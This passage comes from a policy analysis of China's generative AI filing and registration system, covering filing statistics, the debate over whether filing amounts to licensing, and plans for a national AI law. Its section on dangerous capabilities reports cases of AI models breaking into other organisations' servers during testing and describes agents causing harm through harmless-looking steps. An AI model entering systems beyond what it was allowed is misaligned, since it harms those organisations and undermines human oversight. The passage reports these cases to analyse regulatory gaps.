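The press also seems to have missed many filings. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) cites a CAC report that 64 services had completed the filing by December 2023. That is over 40 more than the press had counted in early November, so the additional services either completed the filing in the last weeks of the year or did so unnoticed.

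The CAC published its first register in April 2024, which made such guesswork unnecessary. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) dates later notices of new filings to December 2024, April 2025 and July 2025, and they have appeared every two months since September 2025.

| Date | Model filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 to 11, according to the press | |
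| November 2023 | About 20, according to the press | |
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| January 2024 | 14 more, according to the press | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | 159 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The official totals imply 238 new filings in 2024, or about 20 a month. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 in 2025, about 37 a month. There were 497 in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month. Only 48 services completed the filing in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert gives 72 for March and April. 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 for May and June, and the figure rose to 133 for September and October.

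Registrations have grown even faster, from 330 in 2025 to 520 in the first ten months of 2026. In July and August they overtook new filings, with 133 registrations to 124 filings, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The gap widened in September and October, when there were 224 registrations and 133 filings. More new products are therefore taking the lighter route of registration, which may also have been open to Zhihu's search assistant when it added DeepSeek-R1.

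The CAC's totals apparently count all completed filings, including those for any services that have since closed, because each total since the end of 2024 has equalled the previous one plus the new filings. The total of 1,245 is also not a count of advanced Chinese models. The 93 services added between April and June 2025 included ones from the delivery company Shunfeng and the phone and car maker Xiaomi, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

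Filing has also spread beyond the capital. Beijing accounted for 44% of the first register. By 28 October 2026, the city had 325 filed services (京报网, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), about 26% of the national total.

### What an entry contains

Each entry gives only the model's name, the company, the place and a filing number, which may add a little more information. Quark's number, Guangdong-quarkman-20231116, seems to combine a province, a product name and a date.

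The register does not identify the model's version, size or base model. The CAC does not publish test scores, the number of review rounds or any changes that officials demanded. It also does not name applicants that gave up or are still waiting, so outsiders cannot work out a pass rate. For example, the 133 filings of September and October 2026 could have come from 150 applicants or from 500.

Waiting times are nearly as unclear. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This figure is hard to compare with the five months that 崔 and colleagues allow for preparation, because the two months may not start until the office accepts the file.

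The latest notice also records a change to only one existing filing in two months, which is very few for a register of more than 1,100 services, given how often developers update their models. Perhaps companies fail to report changes, or the CAC handles most of them without an announcement. More likely, an ordinary update does not count as a change to the filed information. If so, the model behind a 2023 entry may now have little in common with the one officials tested.

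The CAC has started to single out some kinds of product. In July 2026 it announced seven services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence (网信北京, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). By November, Apple had completed a filing for the same service on tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A filing can apparently be tied to particular devices as well as to a model.

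The September and October filings also include one service for human-like interaction, the category that the July 2026 rules on AI companions cover. Other companion apps may have filed earlier as ordinary chatbots, so the figure is a poor measure of how many are on the market.

### Notification or licence

Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Bit Wise contrasts the views of two leading scholars. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI companies now only have to file their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that in practice regulators began treating the procedure more like licensing.

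The official wording supports Zhang's view. The CAC calls the procedure filing, says its purpose is to promote innovation and orderly use, and mentions neither approval nor refusal in its notices. The Interim Measures give it no explicit power to reject a service, and the final Article 17 dropped the draft's requirement to finish the procedure before launch. Companies' chance to resubmit, which lawyers stress, also supports this view. On this view, the regulator collects information and helps companies correct faults, and the register's steady growth shows that it does not keep many of them out.

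The growth is the weakest part of this argument, because a licence can be held by millions of people, as driving licences are. The consequences for a company without a filing number matter more. It is not supposed to open its service to the public, and officials can order the service offline if it does. To get the number, its model has to pass tests that the authorities run themselves. A start-up can try again, but that doesn't help if it runs out of money while it waits.

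Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a rule issued by ministries, such as the Interim Measures, cannot create a new licence. An authority that refuses a licence must also give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. By calling the procedure a filing, the CAC avoids both constraints, and applicants lose these protections.

Chinese legal scholars had noticed this pattern before generative AI. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, counts about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve filing, and warns of "filing-style licensing". Wang sorts filings into preventive, notifying and after-the-fact types, based on when they take place and how the authority reviews them. In Wang's account, filing should be a duty to inform the authorities and should not prohibit anyone from carrying on an activity. Model filing fails that standard because the company has to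 wait for the result.

Wang says that filing is not an "administrative factual act", roughly an official act that does not itself change anyone's rights or duties. But Liu Tianlong (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the law should treat algorithm filing as one, which would settle a dispute that has hindered the system. Liu's position suits algorithm filing well, since a company may file after launch and its right to operate does not obviously depend on the CAC's answer. It would be much harder to defend for model filing.

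Another reform proposal, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), would confirm that the filing authority's job is to receive documents and check the procedure. Regulators would then supervise companies mainly through random inspections, remote checks and credit ratings. This would make the process closer to an actual filing. It would also move the main check to after launch, when a faulty model may already have millions of users, and the CAC is unlikely to accept that for political content.

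On balance, model filing works as a licence, though it isn't legally one. Algorithm filing is much closer to a notification. Registration falls between the two because it comes before launch but is less demanding than model filing. If the lawyers Zhang cites were describing the less demanding cases, Zhang and Sheehan may disagree less than they appear to.

### Evidence of effects

The system's effects are much harder to determine. Bit Wise calls the algorithm registry relatively poorly understood, even though it is a central tool for enforcing China's AI rules. Research on it relies largely on interviews and legal analysis, partly because of the secrecy that Liu criticises. Without test results or a record of failures, researchers cannot compare models before and after review.

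Any effect is most likely to appear in political content. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China argues that political requirements increasingly enter the design and operation of Chinese AI systems. The filing standard is one obvious way this happens, since it sets minimum refusal rates for forbidden questions.

A Chinese model that refuses many political questions would be weak evidence of what filing does. Its developer also has to obey content rules that are much older than generative AI, and the model may have learned from text that was already censored. A more informative experiment would put the same questions repeatedly to a downloadable model and to the filed service built on it. This would measure the effect of the service's filters and further training, but it would miss any caution the developer had built into the downloadable version with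 the review in mind.

Enforcement has left more of a public record. The CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI in April 2026. By the end of its first phase, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. For comparison, filings and registrations totaled 1,586 at the end of June.

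The comparison suggests that the register covers only a small part of what is on offer, but it is rough because the CAC's total may include products that would never need their own filing. The total also combines unfiled services with filed ones that broke content rules, and removals with milder measures.

In 2025, officials in Jiangsu found 92 websites and apps that had not filed and ordered them to do so by a deadline. Some of the register's later growth may therefore come from services that were already operating.

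### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The review mainly covers what a model says to the public. None of the five risk groups in the current standard specifically covers helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or a model deceiving its developers or evading their control. The ban on content that promotes terrorism or violence would still catch some dangerous requests, but a model that refuses a question about explosives may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it.

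The tests are also limited because testers only put questions to the model and judge each answer. An AI agent can do harm through a long series of actions, such as finding a password, logging in to a system and copying files, while every message it writes looks harmless. Checking a sample of 1,000 answers would do little to detect this kind of harm.

The biggest gap in model filing may be its timing, because a company could train a very capable model and use it internally for months before it had anything to file. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article by 凤凰AI研究院 on the Chinese news site ifeng, recounts two American cases from that year. An OpenAI model broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during evaluations. Filing would probably not have helped if a Chinese company's model had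 done the same, because the incidents happened in testing and the Interim Measures exempt research and internal use.

This limit applies to only one procedure, and other Chinese laws on hacking and data security would still cover such an incident. The filing system grew out of rules for online information services and still focuses on the same issues. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes those earlier rules partly to face-swapping apps and investigative journalism.

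### National law in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a general article on AI that supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not set up a filing or licensing procedure for models. The amendments also raised several fines, which could affect AI providers because the Interim Measures refer violations to that law first.

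China still has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a regime made up mostly of administrative measures for particular technologies. By April 2026, 解, 任 and 周 considered that regime largely complete.

The government evidently wants further AI rules. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). It made a similar promise on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department there, spoke of safety standards and ethics rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰AI研究院 reports. Developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden,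 the government would offer transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules.

Standards for the whole life cycle could cover the training and internal testing that model filing leaves out. Requiring companies to disclose incidents could also reveal information missing from the register, though Wang did not say whether they would report to the public or only to officials. Neither promise came with a date or a draft text.

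A national law could also settle the argument over licensing because, unlike the Interim Measures, it can create a licence. Scholars have drafted versions of such a law, though these have no legal force. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, includes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500. Another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would grade rules by risk, tighten oversight of advanced systems and cover liability more fully. If the legislature adopted an open licensing system for high-risk AI, it would still have to decide whether ordinary chatbots and search assistants needed a licence or could go back to a filing that only informs the regulator.
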